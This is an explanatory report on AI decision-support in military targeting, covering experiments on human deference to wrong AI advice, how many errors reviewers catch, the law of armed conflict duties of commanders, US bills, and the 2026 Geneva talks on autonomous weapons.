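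The original survey of 9,000 people suggested that those with a moderate AI background defer to AI most readily. With other factors held constant, they had a 25 per cent chance of switching their answer after AI advice, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the overconfidence of beginners. They counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so their results show how often people deferred, not how often doing so misled them. Among the cadets and their comparison group, AI background did not predict who would follow wrong advice.

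Another simulation produced far more deference. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed participants eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried and then decide whether to fire a missile. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible gave random advice. When it disagreed with them, participants reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. Their accuracy fell by 18 and 24 percentage points in the two experiments.

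These rates cover only cases of disagreement, so they are not directly comparable with the cadets' 8 per cent. The tasks also differed in a way that matters for targeting. The picture in the easier aircraft rounds contained the evidence needed to answer, whereas participants in the drone task could deliberate for as long as they liked but had to rely on memory because the evidence was no longer available.

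### Trained professionals with little time

Medical studies offer better evidence on trained people, and some of them vary the time available. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people who work in pathology, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They worked first unaided and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

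The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 under the countdown. Hurried experts with the AI were therefore more accurate than unhurried experts without it, which is the strongest argument for decision-support in a real emergency.

The results look worse when the question is whether the percentage was above or below the 25 per cent needed for a genetic test, which is closer to the decision to approve a target. On that question, the AI's advice turned 29 wrong judgements into right ones and 38 right judgements into wrong ones. Those 38 cases were about 7 per cent of all the assisted estimates. The rate was the same with and without the countdown, but with only 19 such cases in each condition, the study could easily have missed a difference. The mistakes were larger with the countdown, averaging 28 percentage points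 compared with 19 without it. A measure of reliance similar to the weight of advice also rose, from 0.48 to 0.54. Rosbach and colleagues note that a countdown is not the same as a heavy caseload.

A system's good record can make its later mistakes more dangerous. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 80 to 20 per cent. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell less, from 82 to 46 per cent.

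Trauma clinicians handled wrong advice much better. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 clinicians limited time to decide on blood transfusions and brain surgery for simulated patients. A quarter of the AI's recommendations were wrong, yet clinicians who received recommendations along with a summary of the patient's data made better decisions than those without AI. Clinicians saw a wrong recommendation in 71 decisions and switched to a wrong answer after seeing it in only two. The recommendation appeared at the end of each case, when most clinicians had already made up their minds.

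The effect of extra time also depends on whether people see the AI's advice before or after making their own judgement. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two earlier studies, both with non-expert participants. In one, people saw the AI's prediction at the start, and more time helped them move away from wrong predictions. In the other, people decided first and then saw the AI's advice, and more time made them more likely to accept it. In both, people under time pressure tended to stay with whichever came first, the AI's prediction or their own decision.

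### From the laboratory to the targeting cell

Some of this probably happens in real targeting. Wrong advice has made trained professionals perform worse than they did without advice, and experience has reduced the effect but not removed it. Military service does not obviously protect a reviewer from anchoring, and an officer who sees only the software's output is in much the same position as the participants in the drone simulation.

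The percentages from these experiments do not carry over to military strikes. The participants worked alone on puzzles, whereas a deliberate strike passes through analysts, lawyers and a validation board over hours or days. An officer may also know the area, the unit that sent the intelligence and the software's past mistakes. Real consequences could make people more careful, but more care may not stop them from accepting wrong advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants facing higher stakes deliberated for longer but, if anything, deferred more to wrong AI advice.

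Other differences could make real review worse than the experiments suggest. In the aircraft task, the advice was wrong half the time. An army is unlikely to field software that poor, and rarer errors are harder to notice. Officers also work when tired and under orders, against an enemy who tries to deceive them, and they may never learn that they approved the wrong target. Hurried dynamic targeting, or the 20 seconds per name that one source reported from Gaza, resembles the laboratory more closely than a full validation board does. No published experiment has tested serving targeting officers on realistic files while varying their review time, so nobody outside the armed forces can reliably estimate what share of errors they catch.

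### How many errors get through

A hypothetical command receives 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewers who catch 60 per cent of the errors let 40 through, and reviewers who catch 20 per cent let 80 through. In both cases the software is 90 per cent accurate and a human approves every strike, but the second group approves twice as many wrong targets.

**errors approved = wrong recommendations × (1 − share caught)**

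Both catch rates are plausible. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted.

| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Share of errors caught | Errors approved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 40 |
| 100 | 20% | 80 |
| 50 | 60% | 20 |
| 50 | 20% | 40 |

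An army that halves its software's errors expects to move from the first row to the third. If reviewers become less careful because the software has improved, the army could end up in the fourth row, with the same 40 wrong targets as before. There is some reason to expect this, since a review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy.

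*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people labelling images missed a larger share of the items they were looking for when those items were rarer. In one experiment, when one image in ten contained such an item, individuals missed more than half of them.

The catch rate therefore depends partly on the model, so a tester cannot measure the software and the reviewers separately and multiply the results. In the test, real reviewers must use the actual system at a realistic workload, with known errors among its recommendations. Some of these errors should come from faulty source data, as in Minab.

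Such a test must also count the valid targets that reviewers reject. A reviewer who rejected 600 of the 1,000 recommendations at random would catch about 60 errors, as many as the careful reviewers, but would also reject about 540 valid targets. Of the targets this reviewer approved, 10 per cent would still be wrong, the same share as without any review. If the careful reviewers reject no valid targets, about 4 per cent of the targets they approve are wrong.

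A second reviewer helps if they judge independently. Suppose two reviewers each catch 60 per cent of errors, do not tend to miss the same ones, and can each stop a strike. Together they would let through 16 of every 100 errors. If the second approves whatever the first has approved, 40 would get through, the same as with one reviewer.

### What could make approval substantive

As the Minab case suggests, reviewers need independent evidence, meaning evidence that the recommendation was not based on. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives the clearest measurement of what checking adds, though it tested AI reviewers rather than people. An AI model checked financial summaries that another model had drafted. It caught none of the planted errors with no lookups in the company accounts, 32 per cent with one lookup, 48 per cent with three and all of them with nine. The human experiments also suggest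 that independent evidence helps, but they did not compare the same reviewers with and without it.

A related measure is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's recommendation. Researchers have tested this on people several times, and Mastrianni and colleagues report that it can reduce acceptance of both good and bad AI advice.

Several experiments have varied how much time people had, with mixed results. Among pathologists, more time reduced the size of the worst errors but not their number. In other studies, the effect of time depended on whether people saw the advice before or after deciding.

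The cadets' results give some reason to think training helps, and experienced pathologists and radiologists relied less on wrong advice. But all of these studies compared people who already differed in training or experience. A firmer test would randomly assign officers to a course on a particular system's typical failures and then measure how many planted errors they catch.

**Authority to refuse.** An officer must be able to stop a strike or send the file back for more evidence, and must have a workable alternative if the launcher is still a threat. The drone-delivery experiment included a button for refusing every option, but pressing it solved nothing and people rarely used it. This is indirect evidence that a right to refuse is of little use without an alternative. None of these experiments measured how well reviewers use the power to demand more evidence.

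None of these studies varied the penalty for refusing an AI's recommendation. Some of the trauma clinicians feared losing their team's trust or facing legal trouble if they went against the AI, and a junior surgeon expected to find refusing harder than senior colleagues would. Officers could have similar fears about a superior who wants a longer target list by morning. A command that judges its staff by the number of targets they process punishes refusals even if no rule forbids them. An experiment could easily vary the penalty by paying one group for every approval and another only for correct decisions.

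## What the law of armed conflict requires of commanders who rely on AI advice

Under the law of armed conflict, a commander must check a target as thoroughly as possible before approving it, so a signature on a target list is not enough by itself. The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and applies mainly to wars between states. More than 170 states have joined it. The United States, Israel, Iran and Türkiye have not, but customary law binds them to the same basic precautions. The Protocol does not mention AI. Its duties fall on people, so a commander who hands part of the work to software is still fully responsible for meeting them.

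### What Article 57 requires

Suppose the commander's screen shows a recommendation to strike the warehouse next to the bakery because the warehouse contains a rocket launcher. Article 57 of the Protocol first requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Wolf (2025) argues in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that this duty covers every stage at which a mistake can enter, including the choice of software and of the features it looks for. In Wolf's example, planners carefully establish that a factory is a military objective, but pilots must attack it from so high up that they cannot tell it from civilian factories nearby. If the duty ended with the planners, the pilots could strike a civilian factory by mistake despite the planners' care.

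Article 57 also requires commanders to minimise civilian harm and refrain from disproportionate attacks. A commander whose software offers a single plan must still consider a smaller warhead or a later hour, and weigh the expected harm in the bakery.

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack continues after approval. When Britain joined Additional Protocol I, it declared that this duty extends only to people with the authority and the practical possibility to stop the attack. A new image showing people queuing outside a bakery in the strike area therefore helps them only if it reaches someone who can stop the attack in time.

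### Doubt and the reasonable commander

Article 50 requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to assume that they are. Article 52 sets a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as schools. States disagree about how much doubt triggers the presumption. Britain applies the Article 50 presumption only to substantial doubt that remains after the commander has assessed the available information. Neither article binds the United States as a treaty rule, but since 2023 the Pentagon's Law of War Manual has directed commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

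Software usually reports uncertainty as a number, but the Protocol sets no numerical threshold. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, point out that there is no agreement on whether a high level of certainty means a score of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. The certainty required also varies with the situation. They expect more certainty from a headquarters that picks its own targets and timing than from a patrol returning fire in an ambush.

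Someone still has to decide how closely a person must match a profile before the software lists them. In an example adapted from Wolf, software searches a city for the 990 members of an armed group by looking for a set of traits. If it lists only people who show every trait, it finds 495 members, half of the group, and wrongly lists 5 civilians. If accepting people who show most of the traits produces a list of 810 members and 90 civilians, the lower threshold has added 315 members and 85 civilians. Whoever chose that threshold made a decision about verification before anyone reviewed a file. Wolf's first precaution is to measure this error rate, because it determines how much another check would help.

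A court judges a decision to attack by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time or reasonably obtainable. An honest and reasonable mistake is not a violation, even if many civilians die. A commander who attacks without making feasible checks breaches the duty to verify targets, even if the target turns out to be a military objective.

Sari and Evans apply this standard to a fictional case from a set of cards that British defence scientists helped develop for discussing AI ethics. A commander orders an urgent strike that an AI system recommended. The system's information about civilian movements is wrong, and the strike causes excessive civilian harm. If the commander expected no civilian harm, the issue is verification. If the commander expected some and judged it proportionate, the issue is also whether that judgement was reasonable.

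The commander could lawfully have relied on the system with good reason to believe that it met the legal standard for the task, while also considering other available information. Without that assurance, the staff had to review the output themselves, which might have meant going through the intelligence again by hand. Sari and Evans concede that this would slow targeting to human speed and call into question the point of having the software. But they write that a commander who had neither the assurance nor the review might as well have flipped a coin. The cards describe the result as a "tragic outcome", whereas Sari and Evans hold that a strike ordered on that basis would violate the law.

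They are more cautious about letting software judge proportionality, because no formula can weigh civilian lives against military advantage. A commander could use software to estimate how many people are in the bakery, then personally weigh the risk to them against the military advantage. To adopt the system's whole assessment, the commander would at least have to understand and accept its exact reasoning, unless there were grounds for absolute confidence in it.

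### Whether a fast attacker can plead lack of time

The Protocol does not define "feasible". The usual definition comes from a later treaty on mines, which Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cites. That definition covers precautions that are "practicable or practically possible" given the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Wolf reads this as meaning that a check is feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military drawbacks, which may include delay, extra staff, danger to the attacker's own troops and enemies who escape.

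This gives a fast attacker a serious argument. If hitting a thousand sites on the first day stops missiles from reaching the attacker's own cities, spending an extra hour on every warehouse may also lead to deaths. The law does not require a state to fight slowly. The officer at the desk has only a few minutes, whoever is to blame for that, and the definition refers to the circumstances at the time.

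Human Rights Watch argues that an attacker should not be able to "manufacture" a shortage of time by choosing an AI-enabled method and then rely on this defence. An article in *JUSTICE*, the journal of an association of Jewish lawyers, also warns that generating targets very quickly may fall short of the duty to use all feasible means to spare civilians. Human Rights Watch cites legal scholarship for its position, not a judgment or treaty provision on the point, and no international court has decided the question for AI-supported targeting.

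In a hypothetical campaign, a command plans to open a war by striking 200 fixed sites in one night, all recommended by software working from a database. The command has ten drones, and each needs 40 minutes to take fresh pictures of one site, so checking all 200 would take 13 hours and 20 minutes. The plan does not allow that much time, so the commander skips the pictures.

Suppose the pictures would reveal half of the software's mistakes. If one in five of its 200 recommendations is wrong, the command will strike 40 wrong sites without the pictures and 20 with them. If one in a hundred is wrong, it will strike two wrong sites without the pictures and one with them. Under Wolf's test, the commander would need a much stronger military reason to skip the pictures in the first case. But the test doesn't specify how long a delay is justified to save a civilian life, so two reasonable commanders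 could disagree about the second case.

The command also chose when to start the war, so it could have taken the pictures over the preceding days, unless the drones would have given the attack away. Even then, satellite images might have been available. Wolf quotes a statement from the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia that a commander must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate information about potential targets, a duty that arises well before the night of the attack.

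Now suppose that, on the same night, the enemy raises a launcher that will fire at a town in six minutes. A 40-minute check is not feasible, and the enemy has set the deadline. The commander must still do what fits into six minutes, such as watching the live video, consulting the no-strike list and weighing the likely harm.

A third commander has promised superiors 400 strikes a day and approves an attack on a warehouse where nothing has moved for a month. Waiting until the next day would only lower the daily total. The commander's claim to have lacked time is very weak, because the only pressure comes from the attacker's own strike quota.

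The better reading is therefore that an attacker may count the military value of speed but must show that value for the particular target or operation, and a planned rate of attack is not enough to show it. Article 57 applies to those who plan attacks as well as those who decide on them, so the commanders who set the tempo and the number of reviewers must take precautions too. An officer given 30 seconds per target may have done everything feasible in that time, while the superiors who designed the process have not. This reading is hard to enforce because an attacker can nearly always claim that delay would have lost the initiative, and the records needed to test that claim are usually secret.

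### Whether the software needs a legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. The requirement clearly covers a new missile, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers software that recommends where to send the missile.

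Sari and Evans examine a similar phrase in Article 57, "means and methods of attack". They define a means as a weapon or the equipment it needs to work, and a method as a way of delivering force, such as aerial bombardment. Software that informs a commander's decision is neither, like a computer used to prepare briefing slides. The same reasoning would place most decision-support systems outside Article 36, although that article refers to "warfare", which is arguably broader than "attack".

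They make an exception for software that passes its nominations to other weapons without any intervening decision, since an automated decision to attack would be a method of warfare. The exception could be large, because it is debatable whether a real decision still intervenes when reviewers have 20 seconds per name and approve nearly everything. The software's legal status would then depend on how a headquarters uses it, which the lawyers may not know when the state buys the software.

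Human Rights Watch describes AI-enabled targeting as a method of warfare and wants it tested thoroughly before use. The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapon reviews also interprets Article 36 broadly, to include how forces use weapons under their doctrine and operating procedures. The guide predates current systems, but a force that starts using an AI tool to nominate targets for most of its strikes has arguably changed its method of warfare in this sense. The ICRC holds that AI may support human decisions in war, but that the people making those decisions remain responsible for applying the law.

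States outside the Protocol have more freedom. According to a United Nations transcript of the 2026 talks on autonomous weapons, Türkiye said that each state should conduct legal reviews according to its own obligations. It would not accept that the draft's legal requirements reflected customary law binding on every state, and said that references to human control and judgement set no new standard. The statement concerned weapons, so a duty to review software that only advises would presumably meet more resistance.

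The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of national policy. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 order on counter-drone equipment. Under the order, lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within ten days of receiving what they need to assess it. Passive sensors and other equipment that does not count as a weapon do not need a lengthy review. The order shows that the extent of legal review can depend on whether officials classify a product as a weapon, though it does not cover targeting software in general.

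Article 57 partly makes up for a missing review. A commander needs good grounds to trust the software, and Sari and Evans accept that these may come from other people's testing. If nobody has measured how often a detection tool mistakes vans for launchers under local conditions, the commander has little basis for relying on it. As Human Rights Watch notes, data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. But Article 57 applies only to particular attacks, and a headquarters may have organised its whole staff around the software before it plans one.

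### Who answers for a wrong recommendation

The state is responsible for violations by its armed forces and must make reparation, whether the mistake began with a sensor, a database or an officer. This responsibility requires a breach. If everyone took all feasible precautions and the software was still wrong, an attack may kill civilians without violating Article 57.

Criminal responsibility is narrower. Intentionally attacking civilians is a war crime, and the Protocol also makes it a grave breach to launch an indiscriminate attack knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm. A commander who believed a wrong recommendation, however carelessly, will often lack that intention or knowledge. Sari and Evans add that relying on unchecked output may make an attack indiscriminate, and that some indiscriminate attacks can suggest that civilians were the real target.

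Under Article 86 of Additional Protocol I, superiors can also be responsible for a subordinate's breach if they had information that should have led them to conclude that the subordinate was committing it, and they did not take all feasible measures to prevent it. A general who receives figures showing that reviewers approve nearly every target within seconds has at least been warned that the reviews may be inadequate.

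An operator whose approval puts a building on the strike list is probably among those who "plan or decide", and so shares the duty to verify the target. An operator who only runs the search and passes on the result has less authority, but may still face discipline for ignoring procedures or concealing a known fault. Low rank does not excuse taking part in an obviously unlawful attack.

Companies that develop AI systems are not parties to the Geneva Conventions, and Article 36 does not apply to software they develop independently of any government. In Britain, however, it is a crime to aid or abet a grave breach, and Sari and Evans think this could apply to company staff who supply AI systems. A firm's conduct also counts as the state's when the firm acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Otherwise, the usual pressure on suppliers comes from contracts and export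 licensing.

### Directive 3000.09 and the American bills

Directive 3000.09, last updated in 2023, has been the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012. It requires official reviews of certain weapon systems before the armed forces develop or field them. It also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition.

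The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon may find and rank possible targets for its operator, who then selects one. A program like Maven can do the same for a headquarters, but it is not a weapon, so the directive covers it only if it is part of one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes Clark, a Hudson Institute analyst, who pointed to the use of AI to plan strikes in the Iran war and said the text before Congress would require governance of such systems too.

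American targeting doctrine has moved towards greater speed. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes an April 2026 revision that expects AI to raise the tempo of operations and envisages systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. The revision warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but provides none. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. According to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons.

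The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June 2026. The draft would put the phrase about human judgement into law and require that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Systems would have to let people supervise them, intervene and take manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses in one place.

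For decision-support, the records could matter most because they would let an investigator see what the software recommended and why, which nobody outside the armed forces can currently establish for Gaza or Iran. The Arms Control Association's summary of the requirements includes neither a minimum review time nor a limit on the number of targets per reviewer. The draft would have the Pentagon's testing office check performance under realistic conditions. The administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

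Other bills are narrower. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would set requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* reports that the bill would keep ultimate authority with a designated human commander and require a new review after significant changes to a system's AI. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require senior approval for certain "high-consequence actions" involving AI, a category that does not obviously depend on whether the system is a weapon. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would bar autonomous systems from carrying out lethal strikes without human authorisation, a rule that an officer would satisfy by approving a nominated target after 20 seconds.

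*Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) concludes that these efforts still leave important gaps in civilian protection. Congress had not settled the final defence bill by October (*Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, National Law Review).

### Whether existing law is enough

Supporters of relying on existing law argue that its general terms apply to any technology. The UN mission that examined the Minab strike, for example, could fault the United States under the ordinary duty to verify. Without asking for a new treaty, Sari and Evans want governments to decide what existing rules require of AI systems and to tell developers. Britain's main guidance on military AI has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law. Türkiye opposes using the autonomous weapons talks as a step towards a binding treaty, and wants them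 to identify points of agreement among states.

Human Rights Watch fears that the existing standard will weaken in practice as armed forces accept less human judgement and treat probabilities as if they were legal assessments. The reasonable commander standard is especially vulnerable, because approving a target within a minute may start to look reasonable if commanders everywhere do it. Human Rights Watch therefore calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. Before lifting it, states would have to ensure, among other things, that the systems' speed and scale stay within what users can mentally handle.

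A moratorium that broad could treat a program that labels tanks in a photograph the same as one that nominates people for attack. Wood and colleagues argue that regulators should instead address particular systems and their uses, because an objection to one often does not apply to another. Their argument is compatible with new rules, but it supports specific rules over broad ones.

Some specific rules would work badly. A ten-minute minimum per target would be too long when a launcher will fire in six minutes, and it would have done little to protect the school in Minab without newer evidence. A required certainty score would be the same for an ambush and for a strike planned for months. Requirements for testing and records avoid this problem because they apply mainly before and after the attack. States could also require every recommendation to show the date of its newest evidence, which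 would take no time even in an emergency. In Minab, an old date might have prompted someone to ask for a recent picture.

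## The autonomous weapons talks and why decision-support falls largely outside them

States have been discussing limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. In September 2026 they agreed for the first time on a description of these weapons. Whether a weapon fits the description depends on who picked the target, people or the system. Software that proposes a target to an officer therefore usually falls outside the description, even if the officer approves within seconds.

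### From expert meetings to a shared text

The talks take place under the CCW, which dates from 1980. Its existing protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). The parties first discussed autonomy in informal meetings, then in 2016 created a Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all of them and consists largely of diplomats.

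By 2019, states in the Group of Governmental Experts had agreed on eleven guiding principles, some of which appear in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The principles confirm that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that accountability cannot pass to a machine. They do not define an autonomous weapon or settle how much control a person must have over one. The Group's 2023 report was more concrete, calling on states to limit the types of target these weapons engage and the duration and scope of their operations.

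Later in 2023 the parties gave the Group a new task, which was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). An instrument could be a treaty, a political declaration or something in between, so governments could work on the same text whether they wanted a treaty or opposed one.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Group, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it as the talks went on. One of the main disputes was over "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter that follows the talks, reports that Israel, Russia and the United States objected to the term in 2025. Russia considered it subjective and unrelated to international law. The United States said that humanitarian law contains no such requirement, that states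 understand the words differently, and that combining judgment and control in one standard would leave even more room for interpretation.

Support for negotiations grew over the same period. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), an international campaign for a treaty. A year later the number was 76, including 70 of the Convention's 128 parties. But the Group worked by consensus, so this majority could not adopt a text by itself.

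### What counts as an autonomous weapon

In the December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a lethal autonomous weapon system consists of at least one weapon and other technology that form a "functionally integrated combination". Together, these parts can find a target, choose it and attack it while no person intervenes. Delegates later changed the paragraph several times. On 4 September 2026, a few hours before the Group adopted its report, the Chair read out how the paragraph should be understood. The United Nations transcript of that session is machine-generated and unofficial, so individual words may be wrong.

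According to the Chair, a system falls under the description if it "is capable of" working in this way. The Group had considered and rejected proposals to judge a system by its designed purpose or primary function. An army therefore cannot exempt a drone by calling it a reconnaissance aircraft if the drone can also find and attack targets by itself.

The Chair also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which defines the main exclusion. It means a group that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. If an officer sees four rocket launchers driving in a column and sends a weapon against that column, the officer has chosen the group, so the weapon falls outside the description. If the officer instead sets the weapon to attack any launcher within ten kilometres, the weapon falls within the description, because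 the officer has chosen only a class of targets and the weapon selects which launchers to hit.

When the Chair invited comments, only Türkiye spoke, mainly about other paragraphs, though it added that it regarded the description as open to future understandings. Colombia and Ireland later referred to the Chair's explanation as part of the basis for further work. Their references give the explanation some weight, but it is still the Chair's reading, and a state could contest it when the talks resume.

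American policy draws a similar line. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only "individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) gives the example of certain guided missiles that home in by themselves on a target a person has identified. Sari (2026) points out that the directive defines an operator as a person, so only a person can make this selection. The definition sets no standard for how carefully the person must select.

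There is a legal reason for drawing the line at the choice of target. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* argues that when a human operator picks the target beforehand, the attacker can fulfil the whole duty to verify it before deploying the weapon. An attacker who launches a munition to search for targets cannot do this, because nobody yet knows what it will find. However, this shows only that the attacker has an opportunity to verify, and in Minab people had that opportunity and still approved a school as a target.

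### Control and human judgement

The report requires "control and human judgment" so that states using autonomous weapons comply with the law. Human Rights Watch had urged delegates to apply the word "human" to both nouns, but in the phrase the United States, Brazil and the ICRC used after the report was adopted, it modifies only "judgment". Italy said people may exercise the control directly or indirectly, which would let them exercise it through limits set before launch. Türkiye likewise does not think the text requires constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

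The draft that the Group debated that week had spelled out what control involves. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, lists four components:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a person can assess whether an attack is lawful
- limits on the scale of an operation, the type of target, the time, the area and the number of engagements
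- an assurance that only a human can change the system's targets and mission
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon

The adopted version is thinner. Norway said at a preparatory meeting the following week that the text lists only some of the measures relevant to control, and Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance. According to the ICRC, the report mostly restates general rules of humanitarian law and does not turn them into instructions for people who develop or use the weapons.

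### What delegates removed at the end

On 3 September, with a day and a half left, the Chair circulated a revised draft that omitted a much-disputed paragraph. The Chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened existing obligations (United Nations, 2026). Austria regretted the deletion. Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum basis for moving forward and warned that further cuts would endanger the whole package. Brazil called further dilution untenable.

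Further cuts followed. On the evening of 4 September the Chair "stopped the clock", a diplomatic device for working past a deadline, and the meeting ended early the next morning. Switzerland and Brazil accepted the result. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. Austria referred only to "a few delegations" that had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

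The final version no longer mentions ethical considerations or the design and development of the weapons. It also omits the requirement in earlier drafts that the weapons be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The Chair's summary describes a softer requirement that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

Other omissions concern changes to a weapon after its approval. Ireland regretted the absence of a requirement for new legal reviews after modifications, and Norway regretted the absence of the rule that a human must authorise material changes to the mission or targets. Türkiye was still stating for the record its interpretation of a provision on mission parameters on the afternoon of 4 September, so delegates probably removed or rewrote that provision that evening.

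States disagree about what is left of the prohibitions. France and Spain welcomed a structure that prohibits some systems and regulates others. Brazil thought the language on prohibitions had been diluted, and Cuba complained that delegates had eliminated prohibitions on use. The ICRC particularly regretted the loss of a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, saying the ban had broad support throughout the three years.

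For decision-support, traceability is probably the most serious loss. If states had agreed that they must be able to reconstruct how an autonomous weapon selected a target, they would have found it hard to justify exempting software that puts a building on a strike list.

### Four systems compared

The first system, the circling munition that searches for rocket launchers, clearly fits the description because it selects which truck to attack on its own, within limits that people set.

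The second is a program at a headquarters that nominates the warehouse next to the bakery as a target. Analysts examine the file, a validation board approves the target and a crew attacks it. The program falls outside the talks because it does not engage anything and people determine the target. The crew's guided missile also falls outside them, because it flies to a place somebody chose. The same was true of the two Tomahawks that hit the school in Minab.

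In the third case, the headquarters keeps the program but gives an officer 20 seconds per target, or 180 approvals an hour. The agreed description, as the Chair explained it, sets no minimum review time. One can reasonably argue that an officer working at this speed has not really "determined" the targets and is only passing on the software's choice. Even if that is right, the program remains outside the description because someone else has to launch the weapon.

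The fourth system removes that person. Once the officer has approved a target, software assigns a drone, sends it the coordinates and launches it, and the drone attacks without further approval. Whether this chain is covered depends on what the officer approved. If the officer approved one particular warehouse, a person selected the target and the chain is not covered, even though everything after the approval is automatic. If the officer approved "launchers in this district", the chain selects among them and is covered, provided that the software and the drone count as one integrated combination. The word "functionally" in the December draft suggests that they can, even if different companies built them.

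A setting that treats an officer's silence after 30 seconds as consent would make the chain capable of attacking without human intervention. On the Chair's reading, this capability should bring the chain within the scope of the talks, even if the staff never use the setting. The same reasoning could cover an air-defence system with both manual and automatic modes.

The hardest case is a list of 50 buildings that software compiled and an officer approved with one click. The Chair's example supports treating this chain as an autonomous weapon, because it involved a formation that the personnel had identified themselves, whereas here the software identified all 50 buildings. A state could still argue that the officer chose a specific group of targets by adopting the list, and the Chair did not discuss lists of this kind.

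| System | Who determines what is attacked | Inside the description? |
|---|---|---|
| Munition that searches for launchers | The munition, within a class that people chose | Yes |
| Software that nominates targets for careful approval | People, on the software's advice | No |
| The same software, with approval in seconds | Formally a person | No, because the software does not attack |
| Chain that attacks automatically after approval | Depends on what the person approved | No for one chosen target, yes for a class, open for a list compiled by software |

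A force that wants to avoid rules on autonomous weapons could therefore add a button that someone must press to approve each target. The fourth system would then no longer fit the description, though the force might choose targets in much the same way as before. The capability test would still cover the system only if it could also attack without anyone pressing the button.

### Which limits could apply to decision-support

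Several of the limits discussed in Geneva would make sense for software that only advises. The simplest is a limit on the type of target. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Other objects become military only through their use and may stop being so. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service.

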